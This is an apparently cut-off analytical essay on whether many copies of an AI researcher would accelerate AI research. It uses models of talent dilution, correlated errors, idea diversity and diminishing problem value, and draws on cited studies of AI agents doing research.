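The main post in *rebooting the singularity* introduces a paper its author wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In the discussion below the post, the author illustrates the argument with Ava, an imaginary machine-learning researcher at a leading company, and a machine that can duplicate her. The question is whether n copies of Ava would do more quality-adjusted research than n additional engineers. The copies would start with only Ava's ideas and training, but they could retrain and think of new things, as engineers do. The additional engineers would be weaker than Ava on average, and the gap would widen as n grew.

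This comparison combines two advantages of copying. Suppose Ava produces 20 units a year, and of the next 100 engineers the company could hire, 50 would produce 10 units each and 50 would produce 4. A hundred copies of Ava would produce 2,000 units, while the hundred engineers would produce 700. But a hundred copies of one of the 10-unit engineers would produce 1,000. So only 300 of the 1,300 extra units come from avoiding the decline in quality among new hires, and the other 1,000 come from Ava being better than anyone the company could hire.

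A critic in the same discussion accepted that a few copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion to their number, but expected much less from large numbers, mainly because every copy would have the same blind spots. This objection is about the variety of ideas, so it could be right even if every copy is as able as Ava. The author's reply also assumes that the machine has the mental flexibility of a human researcher.

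The economist Robin Hanson had already applied similar reasoning to emulated people, or software that reproduces a particular person's brain. In the future he describes in *The Age of Em* (2016), employers make many copies of the most productive people, so most workers come from a small number of originals. An emulation would have all the abilities of the original, whose work employers could already have judged. A trained AI model might not have the same mix of abilities as any human.

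Copying has a further advantage over hiring. When a company trains a better model, it can replace every existing copy at once. A university that recruits one outstanding mathematician cannot raise the rest of the department to the same level.

### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to judge how much a workforce of excellent copies would speed up AI research. They imagine three companies with the same total computing power but different amounts of time and different staff.

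| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | All at the median of a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading AI company | All among the world's best |
| Working time | One week | One year | 50 years |

NormalCorp resembles a real company that has grown quickly. It has a small core of experienced people and a share of the best in the field, but it hired most of its staff in a hurry over a few years, taking whoever it could find. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as humans and so do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

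Greenblatt and Lifland think NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of work. They argue that if worse, slower and fewer staff would hold a company back that much, then better, faster and more numerous staff should help it by a similar factor. They expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Someone who accepts the first comparison but not the second has to explain why human companies happen to be near the point where better staff stop making much difference.

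The thought experiment changes speed, numbers and ability together, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from avoiding dilution. A simple model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) separates speed from numbers. It replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that each think 30 times as fast. The model has a λ of 0.6 and gives equal weight to researchers' thinking and computing power for experiments. The extra copies multiply the rate of progress by 2.8 and the extra speed multiplies it by 5.5, for a total of about 15.

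If the company had instead hired 30 times as many people from a fixed pool with a tail exponent of 3, the same equation would give a factor of 2.0 rather than 2.8. Avoiding dilution therefore makes progress 40 per cent faster in this example, much less than speed contributes.

Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that their two comparisons are not symmetrical. SlowCorp has lost NormalCorp's best researchers, although its median researcher is no worse. AutomatedCorp's median researcher is much better than NormalCorp's, but its best researchers are no better. If a few outstanding people determine which ideas a company pursues, losing them could hurt the company more than adding thousands of equally good researchers would help it. Dilution would then also matter less, because a company that hires weaker people still has its best ones. The copying argument is strongest for work in which everyone's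 contributions add up.

### The corrected exponent

Since most estimates of λ come from human workforces and may include some dilution, a forecast for equally able copies should correct them. Suppose that the flow of new ideas grew as n^0.4 when n, the number of researchers, increased. If people joined from a fixed pool in order of ability, that exponent is λ(1 − 1/α), as in the ranking model. With an α of 3,

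λ = 0.4 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 0.6

Equally able copies would therefore make the flow of ideas grow as n^0.6. A hundredfold expansion would yield about 16 times the output (100^0.6), whereas a human expansion would yield about 6 times (100^0.4). The correction is larger if ability is more unequal. With an α of 2, λ is 0.8 and output would rise 40-fold. That is still well short of a hundredfold increase, because the copies would still duplicate some work.

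A fixed pool is the most favourable assumption for copying. If the pool of talent grew during the human expansion, there was less dilution to remove, and more of the shortfall must have come from duplication. Suppose that the pool grew as n^s, where s is 0 for a fixed pool and 1 for a pool that grew as fast as the workforce. The measured exponent is then

λ × (1 − (1 − s)/α)

The table applies this to the same measured exponent of 0.4 and the same α of 3.

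| Growth of the pool while the workforce grew hundredfold | λ | Output from a hundredfold increase in copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 16 times |
| Tenfold | 0.48 | 9 times |
| Hundredfold | 0.4 | 6 times |

The United States since 1960 is close to the middle row. By Ekerdt and Wu's figures, the number of researchers rose sixfold while the labour force grew about 2.6-fold, which would give a λ of 0.47 and again about 9 times the output. The true correction may be even smaller, because removing barriers against women and minorities enlarged the pool by more than the labour force grew. But a company that wants to multiply its staff within two or three years has to hire from the existing pool, so copying has its full advantage over that kind of hiring.

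Whether λ should be raised for copies also depends on where the forecaster's value comes from. Forethought uses 0.6 but knows of no good evidence for it. If 0.6 applies to human headcount in a fixed pool with an α of 3, the right figure for copies would be 0.9, and a hundredfold expansion would yield 63 times the output. If 0.6 already applies to equally able researchers, raising it would count the benefit of copying twice.

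### Uneven ability

These calculations use a single number for a copy's ability. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) is a set of interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. One interviewee thought it very unlikely that AI systems would match humans in everything except speed, and said they would probably be much better at some things and worse at others.

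Weaknesses shared by every copy could matter a lot if, as in Shockley's model, a researcher's output is the product of their abilities at eight successive steps. Suppose an AI researcher is 50 per cent better than the average researcher at six of the steps, such as writing up results, but only a fifth as good at each of the other two, thinking of a problem and recognising a worthwhile result. Its output would be 1.5^6 × 0.2^2, or 46 per cent of the average researcher's. A human colleague might make up for these weaknesses, but another copy would be weak at the same two steps.

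Recent evidence points to a profile of this kind. AI agents (models that can plan and carry out tasks on a computer) have beaten human experts at research tasks with a fixed score, such as finding faster ways to train small language models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without such a score. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each of the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables is given data that differ from its training data.

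Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions. They reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. They failed mainly at judging what to do next. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

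A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. The evidence still comes from only two papers and a handful of runs, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. The result may not hold for long, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. The pattern of failures also surprised specialists, since 9 of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction before the experiment expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors.

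The AI companies' own reports are more favourable but harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped carry out the later stages of a smaller model's training and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document on the model's capabilities and risks does not mention this. It is also unclear from the time saved on one project how much of the work required judgement, or whether ten times as many copies would have saved more.

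If the two case studies are typical, more copies would give a company more engineering but little more judgement about what to study. The company would still need people for that judgement, and it could get more of them only by hiring, with the usual decline in quality. It is uncertain how much this would slow AI research. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much is improving a known score, which agents already do well.

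Many copies could make up for some poor judgement if the company could reliably pick out their best results. The AI reviewers in the study are a hopeful sign. They found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether that reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

### Cheaper copies as weaker entrants

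Copies of a model are equally able only if each has the same computing power. A company with a fixed amount of computing power can run more copies by using a smaller model or by giving each copy less computing time. Either choice may lower the copies' average ability.

Suppose that a copy's ability is proportional to its computing power raised to the power κ. If n copies share a total amount of computing B, each has B/n, and the effective research input is

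Z = n × (B/n)^κ = B^κ × n^(1−κ)

This is the ranking formula with computing power in place of the talent pool and κ in place of 1/α. If κ is one-third, running ten times as many copies on the same computers leaves each with 46 per cent of its former ability, so their total ability rises only 4.6-fold. Hiring ten times as many people from a fixed pool with an α of 3 would raise the total by the same factor.

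But the company can reverse this kind of dilution by shutting down half of the copies and giving the rest twice the computing power, whereas a university cannot turn ten weak researchers into five better ones. If the company can afford twice as many computers, it can also double the number of copies without making them weaker.

Forethought's figures suggest that a company doing research would lose more than it gained by running more copies of a smaller model. Forethought estimates, from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, that doubling the effective computing power used to train a model is worth about as much as quadrupling the number of copies. It also cites a rule of thumb that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the size of the model. The computing power needed for training then rises with the square of the model's size, so a model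 trained with half as much is about 71 per cent as large and costs about 71 per cent as much to run. The same budget would therefore run about 1.4 times as many copies, fewer than the four times needed to make up for the weaker training.

By that estimate, a company that switched to the smaller model could run 1.4 times as many copies, but each would be worth only a quarter as much, so its effective workforce would shrink by about two-thirds. The estimate is speculative, and a small model may do routine work as well as a large one, so a sensible company would use its best model for the hardest research and cheaper ones for simple tasks. Average ability would fall, but mainly in work where ability makes little difference.

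Cutting thinking time can work better. The critic of the Ava argument cited results from OpenAI in which accuracy rose by roughly equal steps each time the computing power was multiplied by the same factor. If a copy completes 60 per cent of its tasks with eight hours for each, and the rate falls by 5 percentage points whenever the time is halved, it completes 45 per cent with one hour for each. The computing power for one eight-hour attempt then supports eight one-hour attempts at different tasks, and on average 3.6 succeed instead of 0.6. A company with many separate tasks would accept the lower success rate, but for a single problem that needs long and continuous thought, it would do better to run fewer copies for longer.

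More thinking time helps only if the copies use it well. In the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it and their own reviews still recommended rejection.

The first AI systems able to replace researchers may also each need a lot of computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its chips to run its 200,000 AI researchers, but they think a company might at first have fewer and slower ones. If each needed ten times as much computing power, the same chips would support 20,000. They assume that, in a workforce of this size, the rate of progress grows only as the number of researchers to the power of 0.3, so a tenth as many would halve it. They expect the computing power needed per AI researcher to fall quickly after that.

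### How much better the best researchers are

The gain from copying the best researcher rather than an average one depends on how much better the best one is. Pay suggests the gap is enormous. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts a postdoctoral researcher's pay at about $50,000 a year and that of the most sought-after people at leading companies at over $30 million, more than ten times what most of their colleagues earn.

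However, small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and several slightly weaker people together cannot do the same job. Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so a small improvement is worth a great deal. Companies also have only enough computing power to test some of their ideas, so good judgement about experiments is hard to replace with more staff.

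A researcher who is twice as good as the median could therefore earn many times as much. Top researchers may also earn more because they manage teams or know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. But differences in pay can also be smaller than differences in ability, since pay varied less than output in Shockley's laboratories.

The next table applies the ranking model to a workforce that grows a hundredfold from 4,000 researchers, the number at NormalCorp, with a λ of 0.6. Output is relative to that of the original 4,000.

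| Best researcher's ability, relative to the average | Tail exponent α | Output from hiring people | Output from copying an average researcher | Output from copying the best researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| 11 times | 3 | 6 | 16 | 65 |
| 32 times | 2 | 4 | 16 | 127 |

The case for copying the best researcher is strong only if ability varies widely, because wide variation both makes dilution severe and makes the best researcher worth copying. If the best researcher is only twice as good as the average, hiring causes little dilution and copying the best achieves just twice as much as hiring. If the best is 32 times as good, hiring causes severe dilution and copying achieves more than 30 times as much.

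Forecasters who expect very fast progress tend to assume a large gap between the best researchers and average ones. Forethought expects the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. It also quotes estimates from the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development. By those estimates, systems that match the best programmers but have weaker research judgement would speed up progress in AI software 5-fold, while systems that match the best researchers in every respect would speed it up 417-fold. The forecasters derived both figures by analysing possible time savings, since nobody can yet observe either kind of system at work.

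In 2024, Forethought asked five people to imagine that 30 fast copies of every employee had taken over their company, and to estimate how much particular improvements would speed up a project. They disagreed widely about the value of better judgement. Their estimates for experiments cover only the experimental part of the work.

| Researcher | Better-designed experiments | Better allocation of people and computing power |
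|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | Less than 1.5 to 2 times as fast | About 1.5 to 2 times as fast |
| 3 | 2 to 4 times as fast | 10 to 100 times as fast |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times as fast | Little difference |
| 5 | 10–15% faster | 5% faster |

One interviewee thought that nearly optimal experiments would not be much better than those competent researchers already design, partly because noise in the results limits what anyone can predict. Another suspected that a few experiments account for most of the value, in which case choosing them well would matter a lot. If even near-perfect design saves only 15 per cent of the time, differences in design skill cannot matter much, although the estimates do not directly measure the gap between good and average researchers. Someone could still be far better than others at choosing which question to study.

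Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure the quality of AI researchers. Existing tests mostly consist of small, separate tasks, whereas real projects have vague goals and require many people to coordinate. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they find the same two insights. By the same reasoning, copying the superstar would not help much, because every copy would find the same three.

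## When copies have the same ideas

Two equally able researchers can add different amounts to a team. Suppose a company has 100 problems and a researcher who can solve 60 of them. If a second researcher can also solve 60, and their successes are unrelated to the first researcher's, the total rises to 84. A copy that solves exactly the same problems as the first researcher would leave the total at 60. Average ability is the same in both teams, so measuring dilution would not reveal the difference.

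Real copies of an AI model are slightly less alike, because a language model generates text partly at random and two copies can answer the same question differently. But they have the same training, so they tend to draw on the same facts, use the same methods and miss the same things, as the critic of the Ava argument feared. The correlation between copies' results, ρ, is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A high ρ means more duplicated work, so a workforce of copies could have a lower λ than one of equally able people.

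### Averaging, searching and dividing up tasks

How much correlation hurts depends on how the company uses its copies. It might average their judgements, search their ideas for the best one, or give each copy a different task.

Averaging suffers most. Suppose that n copies each forecast the result of an experiment. If each forecast's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average forecast has variance

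σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent forecasters, the variance would be σ²/n. The n copies are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters, which is the effective number of copies. If ρ is 0.75, a thousand copies are worth 1.33 independent forecasters. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between copies and leaves the error they share.

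Survey statisticians use this formula when people in the same group give similar answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies it to teams of AI agents and lets ρ vary with team size n, as c × n^(−β). If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number has no ceiling and eventually grows as n^β, so with a β of 0.5 a team must quadruple in size to double its effective number. The study estimates ρ from how often two agents give the same answer after communicating. This method counts a team whose members all work out the correct answer as a single agent, so it can exaggerate how much the members copy each other's mistakes.

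Searching for the best idea suffers less. Suppose that the value of copy i's idea is

average value + σ × (√ρ × C + √(1−ρ) × Eᵢ)

where C is the same for all copies, Eᵢ is particular to copy i, and both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Choosing the best idea can only take advantage of differences in E, so the expected gain over the average idea is

σ × √(1−ρ) × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected value of the largest of n independent standard normal draws. For 1,000 draws it is 3.24. If ρ is 0.75, √(1−ρ) is 0.5, and the best of 1,000 ideas is on average 1.62 standard deviations better than the average idea. The best of 12 independent ideas would be about as good, since m₁₂ is 1.63. A million copies would match about 80 independent ideas.

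When copies work on separate tasks, the correlation ρ doesn't affect their expected total output, which is n times the average output of a copy. It only makes the total less predictable, because the copies tend to do well or badly together. The table gives the number of independent researchers that 1,000 copies are equivalent to in each use.

| Correlation ρ | Averaging judgements | Finding the best idea | Separate tasks |
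|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 240 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 56 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 12 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 4 | 1,000 |

The middle column understates the loss if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. If the logarithm of an idea's value has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 independent ideas is typically about 26 times as valuable as the median idea. With a ρ of 0.75, the best of 1,000 is only about 5 times as valuable as the median. The calculation also assumes that the company can recognise the best idea.

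Most research projects involve all three uses. A laboratory pools opinions on what to fund, looks for one good approach and then divides up the engineering. Correlation should therefore do the most harm when a laboratory chooses what to study, which is where the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were already weakest.

### Similar answers and shared mistakes

The best-known measurements of similarity come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity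 above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor benchmark, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary. They took pairs of answers from the original data that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even at a setting meant to increase variety. The answers do repeat ideas, but much of their similarity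 comes from answering the same question.

Counting the ideas is more informative. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80 per cent of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Answers that gave only one metaphor were about as varied as an even mix of 1.9 ideas. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Nobody has measured how varied human answers to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but did not use it, because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

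None of these similarity scores can be used as ρ in the formulas, because two plans can read alike and differ greatly in value. Shared mistakes are a closer match for ρ in the averaging formula. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
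|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These are different models, often from different companies, so copies of a single model should agree even more. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, which is a bad sign for a company that plans to copy its best one. But people also find some wrong answers more tempting than others, so chance is a low benchmark here as well. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the pattern, since two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

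Correlated errors also make copies poor reviewers of each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A hundred copies checking a research plan could all miss the same flaw, and their agreement would make the plan look safer than it was.

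### What repeated attempts add

If a company can check solutions automatically, for example by running a program, it can have many copies attempt the same problem and keep any attempt that works. If each attempt has a chance s of succeeding, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − s)^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. If s is 1 per cent, 100 attempts solve the problem 63 per cent of the time and 1,000 almost always do.

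Real results improve much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines an earlier finding that, over a set of mathematical problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls only as a power of the number of attempts. On any single problem, failures become rare as fast as the simple formula predicts. But the set includes many problems that the model almost never solves, and after the first few hundred attempts these make up most of the problems still unsolved.

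Suppose a copy has a 2 per cent chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the other half. The average chance is still 1 per cent, but 100 attempts at each problem solve only 43 per cent, and no number of attempts solves more than 50 per cent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that correlation of this kind always lowers the share of problems solved below what independent attempts would achieve. If the unsolved share falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of attempts, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or four times as many when α is 0.5.

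Some problems are hard for everyone, so slow returns alone do not show that copies are worse than a varied group of people. Copies are at a disadvantage on problems that are nearly impossible for their model but only difficult for someone else.

Voting can do even worse. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the right answer 30 per cent of the time, a vote among three copies will sometimes be right, but a vote among a thousand almost never will.

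### Duplicate research ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) made an early count of repeated research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language processing, and discarded any idea whose similarity to an earlier one on the same topic was above 0.8. Only 200 of the 4,000 remained. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, so generating more would have added little.

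The figure of 5 per cent probably exaggerates the repetition. Each idea had to differ from every earlier one, so even a small rate of false matches would discard many new ideas. If two different ideas had a 1 per cent chance of scoring above 0.8, a new idea compared with 200 others would have an 87 per cent chance of being discarded. Schaeffer and colleagues found a rate of false matches far above 1 per cent among short answers to the same request, although they used different software to measure similarity.

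More recent work avoids the cut-off by comparing kinds of idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier studies that could have led to each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and AI ideas, including its own, by the gap they addressed and the kind of method they proposed.

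| | Human ideas | AI ideas, range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12% | 47–64% |
| Main method is combining existing approaches | 5% | 23–39% |
| Variety of motivations (1 = all seven types equally common) | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Variety of methods (1 = all seven types equally common) | 0.92 | 0.72–0.88 |

All nine models had a narrower range of ideas than the human authors, and all leaned the same way, so a company could not correct the bias by switching between them. The instructions may have caused part of the bias, though. Each model was told to find gaps across the papers it had been given, which encourages ideas that connect them, whereas the human authors had no such instructions. The study also compares each model with thousands of research teams rather than with a single scientist, who would surely repeat herself too if asked for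 11,683 ideas.

That comparison is still the right one for a company choosing between copies and a large human staff. If nearly half of a model's ideas are of one type, a thousand copies left to choose their own projects will concentrate on the same part of a field.

### Ways to restore variety

Defenders of copying reply that copies don't have to stay alike. A company can give them different problems, instructions, reading or training. Assigning different problems is the simplest remedy, because it splits a search into separate tasks, but someone has to come up with the problems.

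Rewording the instructions takes almost no effort. In a test by Schaeffer and colleagues it changed the language of the answers, but it is less clear that it produced new ideas. They tried five rewordings of their requests for metaphors, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The answers became much more varied by the numerical measures. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and about twice as many answers could not be classified.

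Varying what the system reads has had a larger effect. *Nova* (2024) describes a system that repeatedly plans searches for papers likely to take its ideas in new directions. It produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas with these planned searches as it did without them.

A company could also mix models with different training. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) argues that identical agents reason similarly and so mostly repeat each other's information, while a mixed group overlaps less. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that mixing suppliers may help only a little. In the Helm data, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. A model one standard deviation more accurate matched other models' wrong answers about 5 points more often.

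Two studies from Anthropic in 2026 tested variety among AI agents doing actual research. In the earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days.

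That team had an advantage because each copy began with a different research direction. A second team of nine, with no assigned directions, soon converged on a few approaches, mainly training a model on its own answers. It improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Wen and colleagues also tried having the model write a large pool of specific ideas beforehand, but the pool was heavily skewed towards the same approach. The comparison between the two teams suggests that variety helps, but there was only one team of each kind, so luck could explain the difference.

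The later study is larger and found no such benefit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The copies posted their results to a shared forum. On most of the ten problems, one type of method dominated. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of proposals used the same approach, and for power seeking, 95 per cent did.

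To see whether different starting points would help, the researchers ran 21 teams on the problem of stopping models from obeying disguised harmful requests. Seven teams had no human guidance, seven gave all five copies the same idea from a human researcher, and seven gave each copy a different human idea. Early on, the methods used by teams with five ideas were as varied as an even mix of 3.7 types, compared with 2.8 for teams with one idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 proposals, and in the second half of the runs all three groups were down to the equivalent of 1.3 types. The unguided teams scored slightly higher than the others, but the scores were too close to show a clear difference.

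The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Wen and colleagues assigned broad directions, which leave a copy room to explore, whereas the later study assigned specific methods and told the copies they could abandon them. The problems and models also differed. The later result deserves more weight because it comes from seven teams of each kind instead of one, but it covers only one problem.

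Convergence can also be sensible. Each copy in the later study could train and score a model in about half an hour, so it made sense to drop weak methods and improve the leading one. Across the ten problems, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no relation between the breadth of a team's search and its score. On one problem, removing the shared forum lowered the improvement from 23 to 17 per cent of what was possible, though this was a single run and the difference could be chance. Sharing results probably makes copies more alike, but it also keeps them from repeating each other's failures. But where feedback takes years, a team that converges early may never learn that it chose the wrong approach.

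Forcing the copies to be original had mixed results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated two of the searches with a rule that another model had to rate each proposal as surprising before the copies could test it. On a 100-point scale, the winning methods' novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, and they scored at least as well as before on the tests the copies were optimizing for. In a separate, open-ended safety audit, the more novel method did much better than the original for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. The copies could therefore produce more varied ideas than they did by default, but the added variety did not reliably lead to better research.

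### When a weaker researcher adds more than another copy

In the earlier example, every copy can solve the same 60 of 100 problems. A human who can solve only 30 is half as able, but if her successes are unrelated to the copies', she will solve about 12 of the 40 problems they can't, while another copy will solve none of them. If her 30 problems are all among the copies' 60, she adds nothing either.

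She must succeed more often than another copy would on the problems that all the existing copies have failed to solve. Her success rate on other problems doesn't matter. This condition becomes easier to meet as the number of copies grows, because a growing share of the remaining problems are ones that another copy has almost no chance of solving.

The same reasoning applies to a search for the best idea. Suppose 1,000 copies have a ρ of 0.75, and a human's ideas vary as much in value as a copy's but are one standard deviation worse on average. Her chance of having the best idea depends on how closely her ideas correlate with the copies'.

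| Correlation between the human's ideas and the copies' | Chance that her idea is the best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 40 |
| 0.375 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.75 | Almost none |

One more copy would have a 1 in 1,001 chance. The human is therefore worth more than the extra copy in the first two rows and less in the last, where she is a weaker version of what the company already has.

A newcomer can improve an average of judgements if the covariance between her error and the copies' average error is smaller than the variance of that average error. Suppose that each copy's error has a variance of 1 and that the correlation between any two copies' errors, ρ, is 0.75. The average of 1,000 copies then has an error variance of about 0.75, and another thousand copies would leave it there. A human whose errors are typically twice as large as a copy's, but uncorrelated with theirs, can reduce it to 0.63 if the company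 gives her judgement 16 per cent of the weight. As one equal vote among 1,001 she would make almost no difference, and with half of the weight she would make the forecast worse.

When the work consists of separate tasks, a different background brings no such advantage, and a strong copy adds more than a weak human. The exception is a task that all the copies do badly.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner partially tested whether such people exist. They paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, and the copies' best method beat the best human one on all seven. Thirty teams that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that chose their own. But the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while the copies' best method was the best of about 150 attempts.

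The researchers' backgrounds were also fairly similar to what the copies had read. All had already published on the problem they chose, and the copies began each search by surveying the same literature. For deception, the best human proposal and the best AI method both relied mainly on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without pressure. People from another field might have had weaker ideas on average but a better chance of finding something the copies would not.

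Whether a human is worth adding also depends on price. The study paid its researchers $150 an hour and about $4 an hour to run each copy. A human proposal took up to eight hours, or $1,200, while a copy needed at most about an hour and a half per tested method, or roughly $6. The human idea therefore cost up to 190 times as much. In the example with 1,000 copies and unrelated ideas, adding a human raises the expected value of the best idea more than 80 times as much as adding another copy, which is not enough to justify that price. With 10,000 copies the ratio is about 500, and the human becomes the better buy. Including the cost of experiments would favour the human further, because testing an idea costs the same whoever proposes it.

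## Weaker problems instead of weaker researchers

A company could avoid repetition by giving every copy a different problem. But if it assigns the best problems first, each additional copy gets the marginal problem, which is the best one still unassigned. The marginal problem becomes less valuable as the workforce grows, so new researchers add less than earlier ones even if they are just as able.

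### Working down a ranked list

Suppose that a research director ranks every open problem in a field by expected value per unit of effort, which is the value of a solution, times the chance of finding one, divided by the work required. Each problem takes one researcher a year, and she assigns them from the top. If the kth problem is worth k^(−1/2), the first is worth 1 unit, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The total for n researchers is

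1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n

which is slightly less than 2√n. A thousand researchers produce about 62 units a year, and 100,000 produce about 631. A hundredfold increase in equally able researchers therefore yields only ten times the value, although no two of them do the same work.

If the kth problem is worth k^(−η), with η below 1, the total grows as n^(1−η). This is the formula for recruiting people in order of ability, with η in place of 1/α. Ability and problem value can also decline together. The table shows what happens when a workforce of 4,000 grows a hundredfold, assuming that the best person gets the best problem and that output is ability times problem value.

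| | All problems equally valuable | The kth problem worth k^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally able copies | 100 times the output | 10 times |
| People from a fixed pool with an α of 3 | 22 times | 2.5 times |

Copying avoids the loss in the second row but not the one in the right-hand column. An economist using the idea production function would read the 10 in the first row as a λ of 0.5, and so could mistake weaker problems for duplicated work.

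The exponent of one-half is only an illustration. With an η of 0.25, a hundredfold increase would yield about 32 times the value. The director can also put a second researcher on an important problem, which is worth doing whenever that researcher would add more value there than on the marginal problem.

### The same list over time

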